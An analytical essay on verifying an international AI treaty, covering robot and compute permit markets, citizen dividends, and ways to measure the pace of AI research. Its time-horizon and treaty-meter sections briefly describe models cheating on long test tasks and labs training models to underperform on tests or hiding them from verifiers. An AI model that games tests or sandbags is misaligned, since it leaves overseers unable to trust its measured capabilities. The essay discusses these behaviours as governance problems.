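If both countries grow by the same factor, China will keep its five-to-one lead. With an American cap of 80 million robots in 2032, China's would be about 400 million, and the gap would grow from 1.6 million robots today to about 320 million. If permits were allocated by GDP, the choice of GDP measure would decide which country gets more.

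The reviewer who finds the permit price too low calls this the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no obvious compromise. They would leave robots out of the main agreement and return to them a year or two later. That would keep a dispute over shares from delaying chip inspections, but robot makers would have a reason to expand quickly in the meantime if they expected current numbers to count.

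Plan A has been criticized for having no procedure for settling disputes between states. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, and that beyond transparency and the threat to each other's compute, countries would have to handle matters case by case. That may be enough for an occasional dispute. But a share of the robot total is worth trillions of dollars a year, and if states renegotiated shares annually, each would have a reason to build factories now to strengthen its claim later.

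Naval arms control shows how long resentment over shares can last. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan failed to win equal limits and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

If China accepted fewer chips in return for more robots, the parties could not set the exchange rate from market prices alone. If a robot permit sold for ten times as much as a permit for one H100e, that ratio would reflect what companies expected to earn from each, rather than how many chips would offset the military value of a robot.

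### Two markets that already exist

The European carbon market opened in 2005, and governments set the first limits before they had reliable figures for emissions. In April 2006 they published the first audited figures, which showed that companies had emitted about 4% less than their permits allowed. The price, which had been near €30 a tonne, more than halved within weeks. Companies could not carry these permits beyond 2007, so even this small surplus drove the price down to a few cents by the end of that year.

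Companies could save the next permits for later years, but the 2008 recession reduced emissions, and by 2013 they held a surplus of about 2.1 billion permits, more than a year's worth. The price fell below €5. The EU then delayed the sale of 900 million permits. In 2019 it set up a reserve that removed 24% of the surplus each year, and it has made the cap fall faster. The price passed €100 in February 2023. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* credits the tighter cap and says covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47%. The recession and cheaper renewable power also contributed to that fall.

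Plan A's caps could produce a surplus much faster. If the cap quadruples every year but the number of robots only doubles, a cap that starts out equal to the number of robots will be eight times that number after three years. A reserve like the EU's could withdraw the unused permits, but rivals would have to agree on the formula for withdrawals in advance, because each would suspect the other of seeking cuts that hurt only its competitor.

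Singapore's car permit market is closer to a robot cap because it covers machines. Since 1990, anyone registering a new car there has needed a ten-year certificate, which the government sells at auction. The government at first let the number of vehicles grow by 3% a year, then lowered the rate in steps, reaching zero for cars in 2018. A certificate for a small car sold for S$2 in November 2008, during the financial crisis, and one for a larger car reached S$150,001 in October 2023. Prices that unstable would make it hard to plan a robot factory, though a minimum auction price would limit how far they could fall.

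Singapore's quota limits how many cars people own but not how much they drive, so the government also charges drivers for using busy roads. Governments could likewise charge for each hour of robot work, but only if inspectors could check the hours.

Companies might also buy permits and leave them idle to make their working robots more valuable. In the example where one million fewer robots raise the value of each by $1,000, this rarely pays. A company with 24 million robots, 30% of the total, would add about $24,000 to their combined value by leaving one permit unused, but would give up the use of a permit worth $200,000. It might still hoard permits to keep a particular rival out of business, because the profits of a monopoly in an industry such as shipbuilding could exceed the cost of the idle permits. Regulators could limit any one owner's share and take back permits that go six months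 without a working robot attached.

### The citizens' dividend

Under Plan A, the US government would pay most of the fees from robot and compute permits to adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032, then reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives a figure of $25,000 for 2033, adjusted for extreme deflation, and adds that the payment is pegged to compute because the prices of most other goods collapse.

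Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $12 trillion, two-fifths of present American GDP. Robot permits would raise that much in 2032, without any revenue from compute permits, if the country added 60 million robots to reach its cap of 80 million and the government sold a permit for each at $200,000. The later payments are harder to check. From 2032 to 2035 the dividend grows 22-fold while a cap that quadruples each year grows 64-fold, so permit prices could fall by about two-thirds and still fund the dividend.

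Under the plan, adults in other countries, except China, would also receive an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035. For about 4 billion people, the initial payments would cost $4.8 trillion a year. The payments would give smaller countries a stake in the agreement but also make their incomes depend on American auctions.

*Common Wealth Dividends* defines such payments as universal cash funded by fees on the private use of common resources, such as land and minerals, and traces the idea to a 1797 pamphlet by Thomas Paine. The usual modern example is Alaska. According to Lester's *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend* (2025), voters there decided in 1976 to put at least 25% of the state's mineral revenues into a permanent fund. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the yearly payment. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment to help close a budget gap,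 and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year.

People who live entirely on a dividend would have more to lose. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* sets out the argument that a basic income depends on the state continuing to support citizens whose work it no longer needs. It discusses giving citizens capital instead, and the means to switch some of it off. A milder version would give every American adult an equal share of the permits, about 0.3 of a permit, to lease to robot owners. The income would be the same, but a government would have to take away property to stop it, which a determined government could still do.

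A dividend also gives voters an interest in the size of the cap. In the same example, revenue rises from $16 trillion at 80 million robots to a peak of $19.6 trillion at 140 million. Voters who considered only their next payment would press to raise the cap by 60 million robots, whatever the effect on the treaty.

Politicians and companies have proposed dividends without a robot cap. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a plan by a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York to respond to large-scale job losses. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a document the same month calling for citizen dividends, a public wealth fund and taxes on robots. Since a tax can pay for a dividend, the case for a cap has to depend on the need to limit robots.

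### Permits for computing

Christoph would apply cap-and-trade to large training runs. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which runs are high-stakes. It would then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for their compute multiplied by a factor *m*, which would depend on independent evaluations. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 4 × 10^26 at *m* = 0.8, and for 7.5 × 10^26 at *m* = 1.5. A developer could therefore save money by improving its security or safeguards against misuse. Auction revenue would pay for audits and evaluation in countries that lack them.

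The multiplier is attractive within one country but would cause problems in a treaty. If every developer lowered its multiplier from 1 to 0.5, the same permits would allow twice as much computing. Each government would also have a reason to favour evaluators who gave its own companies low multipliers. Christoph suggests that countries recognise one another's audits, but this would require trust that rivals lack. Countries could avoid part of the problem by capping total physical FLOP separately and using the multiplier only to divide that total among developers.

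Christoph compares measuring compute to measuring emissions at a smokestack, since cloud companies already log and bill for it. A national regulator with the power to audit those companies could rely on their bills. Because the operator writes the bills, a rival government would need tools such as taps and replay. Developers might split a large run into pieces below the threshold, which Christoph lists among the unsolved design problems. He also concedes that "Compute is not harm" and wants permits to be one layer among several. Like other fixed limits on compute, the cap would become less restrictive as algorithms improved.

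Bornstein and Bedi propose something quite different under a similar name. They want AI companies to use less energy, and they want academics and small firms to be able to compete with the largest ones. Their scheme covers only inference, because they think a cap on all computing would harm research. Each company receives free allowances according to

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*.

*O* is the company's output, measured as the FLOP it uses for inference. *B* is a benchmark for energy per FLOP, and *C* is an adjustment that can favour a company that uses clean power or penalise one that broke the rules the year before. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing, the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy per unit of computing, and *C* is 1. Both receive 90 allowances. If the first company uses 1 unit of energy per unit of computing, it needs 100 allowances and must buy 10. If the second uses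 0.75, it needs 75 and can sell 15.

This formula does not cap total computing. If both companies double their output, their allowances also double once the figures are updated. If the benchmark became 10% stricter while output doubled, allowances would still grow by 80%. Bornstein and Bedi expect a falling benchmark to reduce total FLOP, but it could equally lead companies to buy more efficient chips and do more computing with them.

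They do prove that companies use fewer FLOP under trading, in a model where a company weighs better performance against cost. If each FLOP costs *a* and using *x* FLOP leaves an error of 1/*x*^*k*, the company chooses *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If it can buy or sell allowances for *b* per FLOP, it chooses *x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.03, use falls from 10 units to 5. The number of free allowances doesn't affect this result, so a tax of *b* per FLOP would reduce use by the same amount. They also treat that number as fixed, but under the formula a company that computes more now receives more allowances later, which weakens its reason to cut back.

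The scheme would do little for a treaty meant to slow dangerous AI, and it might do some harm. It does not restrict training, and a price on each FLOP rewards companies for getting the same performance from less computing. Those efficiency gains would also help anyone with a small hidden cluster.

### Prices and cheating

A rising permit price means that companies want more robots or computing than the cap allows, not that the robots have become more dangerous. A software update that made every robot easier for an enemy to take over might not change the price unless owners learned of it and expected to lose money.

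Inspectors also cannot judge compliance from the permit price. In the example above, 10 million unregistered robots would compete with the registered ones and lower the permit price from $200,000 to $190,000. A mild recession could lower it by the same amount. If cheating became common enough, permits would be cheap and the official total would stay under the cap, much as if the policy were working.

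A company that hides a robot saves the price of a permit. At $200,000 a permit, hiding a thousand robots saves $200 million. Lowering the cap raises the permit price and therefore the gain from hiding each robot, so a government that lowers the cap needs to spend more on inspectors at the same time.

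## Measuring how fast AI research is moving

Governments can't issue permits for research progress as they can for robots or computing, which inspectors can count, because nobody has defined a unit of progress. This is a problem for any agreement on the pace of AI. To hold back new algorithms, as Plan A proposes, governments would need a way to detect whether a lab was improving its methods faster than agreed.

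In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) considers "pacing" too vague to act on. It would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage companies that exceeded one to shift chips and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This requires someone to be able to tell when a company crosses a threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Almost all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

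### Choosing a unit

The number of papers published is a poor measure of research progress. One paper in 2017 introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, while thousands of others that year changed very little. Capability has no obvious unit either. Suppose the longest task a model can complete grows from one hour to two in one year, and from two hours to four in the next. The pace of progress doubled in the second year if measured in hours gained, but stayed the same if measured in doublings. An agreement that forbids "twice the present pace" would therefore need to specify a scale.

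Measuring a speed-up in research requires a baseline. If a capability score rose by *a*₀ points a year in an earlier period and rises by *a*₁ points a year now, research has sped up by a factor of *a*₁/*a*₀. Choosing a slower baseline period makes the speed-up look larger.

Analysts can measure a lab's inputs (its staff and the compute it uses for experiments), its activity (code, papers and runs by AI agents) or its results (the capability it gains and the training cost it saves). Inputs usually change first and results last, but a rival fears the results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects, and recommend using several together because no single metric tracks automation perfectly.

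### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure of activity, which it calls the R&D Automation Index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its model Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI did.

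The grades run from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where no human takes part. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

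The rise from under 1% to 26% depends partly on where the AL4 threshold is set. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work past it. The index also doesn't measure speed, since a task that AI leads might take as long as it did before. And because Claude both investigated and graded the tasks, any error in how it judged its own role could affect both steps. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

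A simpler measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google's chief executive said in April that AI wrote 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Tom's Hardware. That rise could mean that Google's total output doubled while its engineers wrote as much code as before, or that total output stayed the same while they wrote half as much. A company could also raise the share by letting its model write longer programs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's account a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster, not a system improving itself.

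One could also count AI agents. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 running at any given time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 1,100 a day each. An outsider with access to the logs could check these numbers. But a company could halve the count by giving each agent twice as much to do.

More activity need not mean proportionally faster research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, people could not review it fast enough. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

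*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding was half of the work and is now ten times as fast, *S* is 1.8. Even if coding took no time, research would only go twice as fast.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software development in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. A treaty that limited coding activity could penalise a lab whose research had barely sped up, or miss one that made a discovery with very little code.

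### Asking the researchers

Staff can say how much AI helps them, but their answers are hard to interpret. In a survey published in May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked people how much AI changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected the multiple to reach 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

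In October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because individual gains don't measure the gain for the whole company. By Amdahl's law, doing half the work 12 times as fast would make the company only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

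Reporting mistakes can also distort a small survey. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a larger sample and finer answer options.

Randomised experiments, which compare how long developers take on tasks with and without AI, should be more reliable. But METR (2026) reported in February that its latest one no longer gave a reliable result. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not time tasks reliably when developers ran several agents at once.

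Measuring how much AI speeds up research will get harder as AI becomes more useful. It requires knowing how fast the same lab would work without AI, and soon no lab may be willing to stop using AI long enough to find out.

### How fast the models improve

Capability scores measure results directly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 tests into one number. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). It also found that progress had sped up by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI links that change to reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning, so a faster rise in the index is not by itself evidence that AI is doing the research.

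Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. It gave METR access to those scores, its compute records and some of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside measurement so far of the pace of research at an AI company. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

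METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of baseline progress in one year. To meet it, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. In August the company told the public that its leading indicators showed a speed-up of less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two but calling a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a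 factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing to US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

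The published estimates depend heavily on the data and the method:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 | Zinner |
| METR's calculation from the confidential report | 1.97 | Brinsa |
| Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 | Infobae |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 | Lorica |
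| METR, across different analyses of the tests | 1.1–2.9 | Lorica |

Anthropic changed its assessment from "not yet" to "met" in under three months, although the main estimates stayed between 1.7 and 2. The change came from including forecasts. Compliance with a treaty limit of exactly 2 would depend on differences much smaller than the measurement error, and on whose forecasts counted.

Even a real doubling takes time to show up. If the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise by 28 points a year instead of 14, it would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 after six. The 90% range for a single model's score is about 3 to 5 points wide, so observers might need half a year of new models to be sure. The research behind those models would have been done even earlier. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration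 only afterwards.

Outsiders also see only the models that a company releases. IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that, with public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and then continued at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The unreleased models make that much harder to argue. Under a treaty, a country that kept its best models secret would appear to be advancing more slowly than it was.

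Capability scores may exaggerate progress because they mostly cover tasks with answers that are easy to check. Models already do very well on narrow research tasks. In one of Anthropic's long-running tests, a model has to speed up a program for training AI, and IFP reports that the company's models now clearly outperform people given the same amount of time. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test on 17 November that used real tasks from its office. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

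The other measure of results is how much less compute a lab needs to train an equally capable model. Chan and colleagues warn that an accurate figure might require training extra models that the lab has no other use for. Epoch AI's estimate of yearly algorithmic gains ranges from 1 to 50, which is far too wide to reveal a doubling.

### When the tests run out

METR's *time horizon* has a more intuitive unit than an index. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In a simplified form, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

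*P* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *h* is the horizon. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete a 16-hour task half the time and a 160-hour task about 9% of the time.

To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and it has few that are long enough for the newest models. Suppose the longest tasks in a set are five that take a person 30 hours each, and a model completes all five. If its chance of completing each task were 55%, it would complete all five about one time in twenty, so its true chance is probably higher. It could be 60%, which by the formula gives a horizon of 45 hours, or 99%, which gives almost 3,000 hours.

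This has already happened to a lesser degree. METR estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Other tests have also become too easy. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that within months, models reach the top of tests that designers expected to remain difficult for years.

Creating new tasks takes a lot of work. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in early 2026. Its headline gives the new growth rate as tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months. At tenfold, a set whose longest tasks take 16 hours would need 160-hour tasks a year later. If METR wrote twenty tasks of that length and had three people attempt each one, the attempts would take 9,600 hours and cost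 more than $1.4 million at $150 an hour. The new set might last another year.

Longer tasks also leave more room for cheating, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the work as intended. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if such attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under a third approach. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings. That is almost three years of progress at the old rate, or a year and a half at the faster one. Two governments could therefore agree on every test result but disagree about whether a rival was a year ahead.

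### Testing the measures as treaty meters

A treaty's measure of research pace has to work when the company or country being measured wants a low reading. Most companies currently want a high one, and Chan and colleagues expect firms with strong test results to publish them voluntarily for marketing and recruiting. If a treaty limited the pace of research, the same firms would have a reason to hold back their best models, train them to do badly on tests, or advise staff to give modest answers in surveys.

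| Measure | Can a rival check it? | Can a lab shift it without changing its research? | Does it move before capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Partly, from payrolls | Yes, with contractors or new job titles | Sometimes, in either direction |
| Compute's share of research spending | Yes, with audited accounts | Yes, through the prices it reports | Usually |
| Experiment compute | Partly, with taps and replay | Yes, by labelling experiments as customer work | Yes |
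| Share of code written by AI | Only with access to the code's history | Easily | Usually |
| Automation index | Only with internal records | Yes, through the choice of tasks or grader | Usually |
| Staff survey | Hardly | Easily | Perhaps |
| Capability index or time horizon | Yes, for models it may test | Yes, by hiding models or making them underperform | No |
| Training compute saved | Only with training records | Yes, by leaving its best method unused | No |

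Some of the inputs can also be misleading even when nobody is trying to deceive. Chan and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of researchers eventually. The number may rise first, because AI makes each researcher more valuable as long as some steps still need people. They also suggest tracking compute as a share of research spending, because they expect labs to spend more on chips and less on people. If a lab spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff, the share is 80%. If chip prices then fall by 30% and the lab buys the same amount, the share drops to 74% even though its research hasn't changed.

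Results are harder to exaggerate, and a verifier that can test a model doesn't need to know how the lab made it. But results are the last evidence to appear. By the time a treaty's inspectors confirm that a rival has doubled its pace, the rival has the improved models and may already be using them to develop the next ones.

Checking a measurement can also expose the research. Anthropic invited METR in but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what caused the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. A rival government would get even less from a company than METR did. It might receive a single number, such as 1.9, which would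 reveal little about the company's methods, but it would have no way to check it.

### Metering the compute used for experiments

An agreement could limit the compute that labs use for experiments instead of measuring their research. Labs could then try fewer ideas. Inspectors would already have records of chips and of the traffic in monitored data centres, and the limit could be set in FLOP, which is a definite unit. It would also take effect before the research produced results.

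One guess is that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute. If the same relationship holds for ordinary research, halving the compute for experiments would make progress about 1.7 times slower, which would nearly cancel the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic.

The parties to a treaty would first have to define what counts as an experiment. A large training run may produce both a product and new knowledge about training, and much of reinforcement learning looks like serving a model to customers. Anthropic has published a breakdown of its compute, but only for one week in July, when about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. A treaty that exempted safety research would give labs a reason to classify more of their work that way. The treaty would also need to require continuous records, since a lab could avoid compute-heavy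 experiments during a sample week.

AI systems that do research need compute to run. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift a lab's compute towards *internal inference*, or running its own models for its own work. If the limit covered only experiments, a lab could use its other chips to run thousands of AI researchers that think harder about which experiments to do. The limit should therefore cover all computing that isn't for outside customers. A lab might then set up a friendly company as a "customer" and run its research agents there. Taps and replay could show which model answered a request, but not who benefited from the answer.

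Small experiments are the largest gap in research metering. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Researchers limited to the smaller size would have seen only a quarter of the advantage, which is an argument for limiting the size of each experiment as well as total compute. But an H100 at its peak rate could do the larger computation in 30 seconds. Even the smaller experiment would have shown that the transformer was better, and it could run on ordinary computers that no treaty would register.

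A compute limit also doesn't account for better choices of experiment. If AI helped labs learn 50% more from the same computing, governments would have to cut the limit by about 40% to keep the pace constant, given the relationship above. Governments could estimate the gain once a year by comparing the compute that legal labs used with the capability they added. This estimate would have the same problems as capability tests, including the lack of sufficiently hard tasks, and the correction would be up to a year late.

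## Disclosing and restricting AI research

Governments that can't measure research reliably could still make labs publish it, or forbid the most dangerous kinds. Plan A relies mainly on publication, so that rivals and the public can spot a dangerous method early. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would instead ban dangerous research and have inspectors keep track of the people able to do it.

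### What labs would publish

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, divides data centres into two types. Inference centres run approved models for customers. Research centres are where companies train new models and run experiments. Almost everything a researcher can see there becomes public, including code, algorithms and the models' written reasoning. The trained parameters, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details instead go into a database that nobody, including the company's own staff, can read directly.

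Everything else goes into a second database, and anyone can request information from it. The answer to each request goes into a free public archive as it leaves the site, so the public learns of most new algorithms almost immediately. Outsiders can also rent computing power in a research centre and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers. Auditors and monitoring devices from both governments check that companies log their work.

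The plan caps outgoing data at about 1 MB per second and auctions the capacity, to keep model parameters from leaking out with the research. A ten-page paper takes up about 30 kB, so 33 papers could leave every second and the cap would hardly slow the spread of ideas. A smuggler who disguised stolen data as research in 1% of the traffic would need about three years to remove a 1 TB model, or ten weeks if it were compressed 16-fold, so protecting a model would take other defences as well.

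The AI Futures Project's plan would record some customer use of AI, although Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that serving customers is different from research. Companies would keep logs when models help with dangerous work, such as building robots or studying pathogens, and guards would carry copies to the research centres for safety researchers. Only models behind the frontier could run without records. A critic of the plan finds this alarming because it limits unrecorded use to 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide and allows up to 100 billion for recorded use. A co-author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger unrecorded share.

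The supplement compares full openness with two more secretive arrangements and gives a "very rough" estimate of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and both governments' auditors at a guarded site; others read redacted reports | 47% |
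| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send messages out | 14% |

### How openness could slow research

The two governments in Plan A would limit algorithmic progress directly and also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises or software designed together with particular chips.

Openness is meant to reduce the reward for discoveries. A company that has to publish a method can't keep rivals from using it, so it has less reason to pay for the research. *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the example of models that reason in "neuralese" instead of readable sentences. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor does. If every company could see that no competitor was working on it, none would need to do so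 itself. With government audits alone, a company might still hope for a private advantage, and would then have a reason to persuade officials that neuralese was safe.

A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* thinks this neglects the advantage of being first. Suppose a method costs $500 million to find and earns its discoverer an extra $300 million a month until rivals copy it. The search pays off if copying takes two months, even though the method is public from the first day.

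In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another critic points out that researchers shared most of the important advances in AI freely. Google published the transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it, and this openness didn't slow the field. But the leading companies now treat their algorithms as their main advantage over competitors and spend heavily to find new ones. Compulsory publication would probably discourage some of that spending, but it would do little to deter academics who want to publish anyway. Most of the slowdown in research would therefore have to come from direct regulation.

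### Cotra's argument for seeing everything

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR, supports total research transparency because she has tried to assess AI companies without it. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to explain in advance how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether models reasoned in neuralese (the four companies said theirs did not), but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

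Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could redact them. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material. When other experts saw it, they raised points that METR had missed. In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks inside a company and could not tell his manager how it was going.

If the research were public, outsiders wouldn't need to know in advance which facts would matter. Governments could also enforce vague rules more easily. For example, several companies have said they avoid putting "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning. "Too much" would be hard to define in a treaty, but competitors' researchers could look at the training and object if they thought a company had gone too far.

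Cotra accepts that the drawbacks are very large. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks countries are more likely to settle for outside auditors, some of whom would work inside the companies.

Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a company that tests its model for deception would have to publish an embarrassing result immediately, so it might choose safety projects that are sure to look good instead. But publication could also help safety, because outsiders could run the embarrassing test themselves.

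### What MIRI's draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that limits on compute would fail without them. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100e outside monitored sites. After three years at that rate, the limit would have to be less than one H100e to offer the same protection.

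Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer reduced the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress at the assumed rate. An approach other than deep learning, the method behind current models, might need far less computing from the start.

Article VIII would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, and into training methods that work across scattered sites or evade the compute limits. It would also restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into "Controlled" work, which governments would monitor and make available for review, and "Banned" work. Countries could not fund, teach, publish, host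 or otherwise help with banned research. A company therefore couldn't avoid the ban by hiring a researcher in one country to operate chips in another.

The line between a specific use and general ability will often be unclear. A hospital team that learns to train a cancer detector on a tenth of the usual scans may have found a way to train any model on less data. The division could rule on such cases and update the categories as the field changes. But researchers would learn from every precise ruling which methods the treaty's experts considered promising.

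### What the checks can reveal

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The treaty's own inspectors would rely largely on people for evidence:

| Check | Evidence it could yield | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | An admission, or accounts that don't match | People who lie or have a rehearsed story |
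| Employment records | Experts who leave public jobs without a believable explanation | Banned work done in spare time or under a false job title |
| Embedded auditors | Code, experiments and conversations inside a former AI lab | Any organisation without an auditor |
| Checks on permitted training runs | A method that isn't on the approved list | Research that nobody has yet used in a monitored run |
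| Whistleblowers | Documents and the location of a hidden project | Small groups whose members are loyal or afraid |
| Challenge inspections | Equipment, records and staff at a suspected site | Files sent elsewhere before inspectors arrive |

Whether this is practical depends on how many people inspectors have to follow. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Interviewing each of the 5,000 twice a year would take 10,000 interviews, which 40 teams could do at one per team every working day. Covering the 70,000 conference attendees at the same rate would take 560 teams, and interviewing everyone who knows the basics would be impossible.

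If 150 of the 5,000 researchers secretly did banned research, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But inspectors would learn something only if that person admitted it or gave an inconsistent account. The draft allows a researcher's home government to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Few people would confess to a foreign inspector in front of the government that employs them for the secret work.

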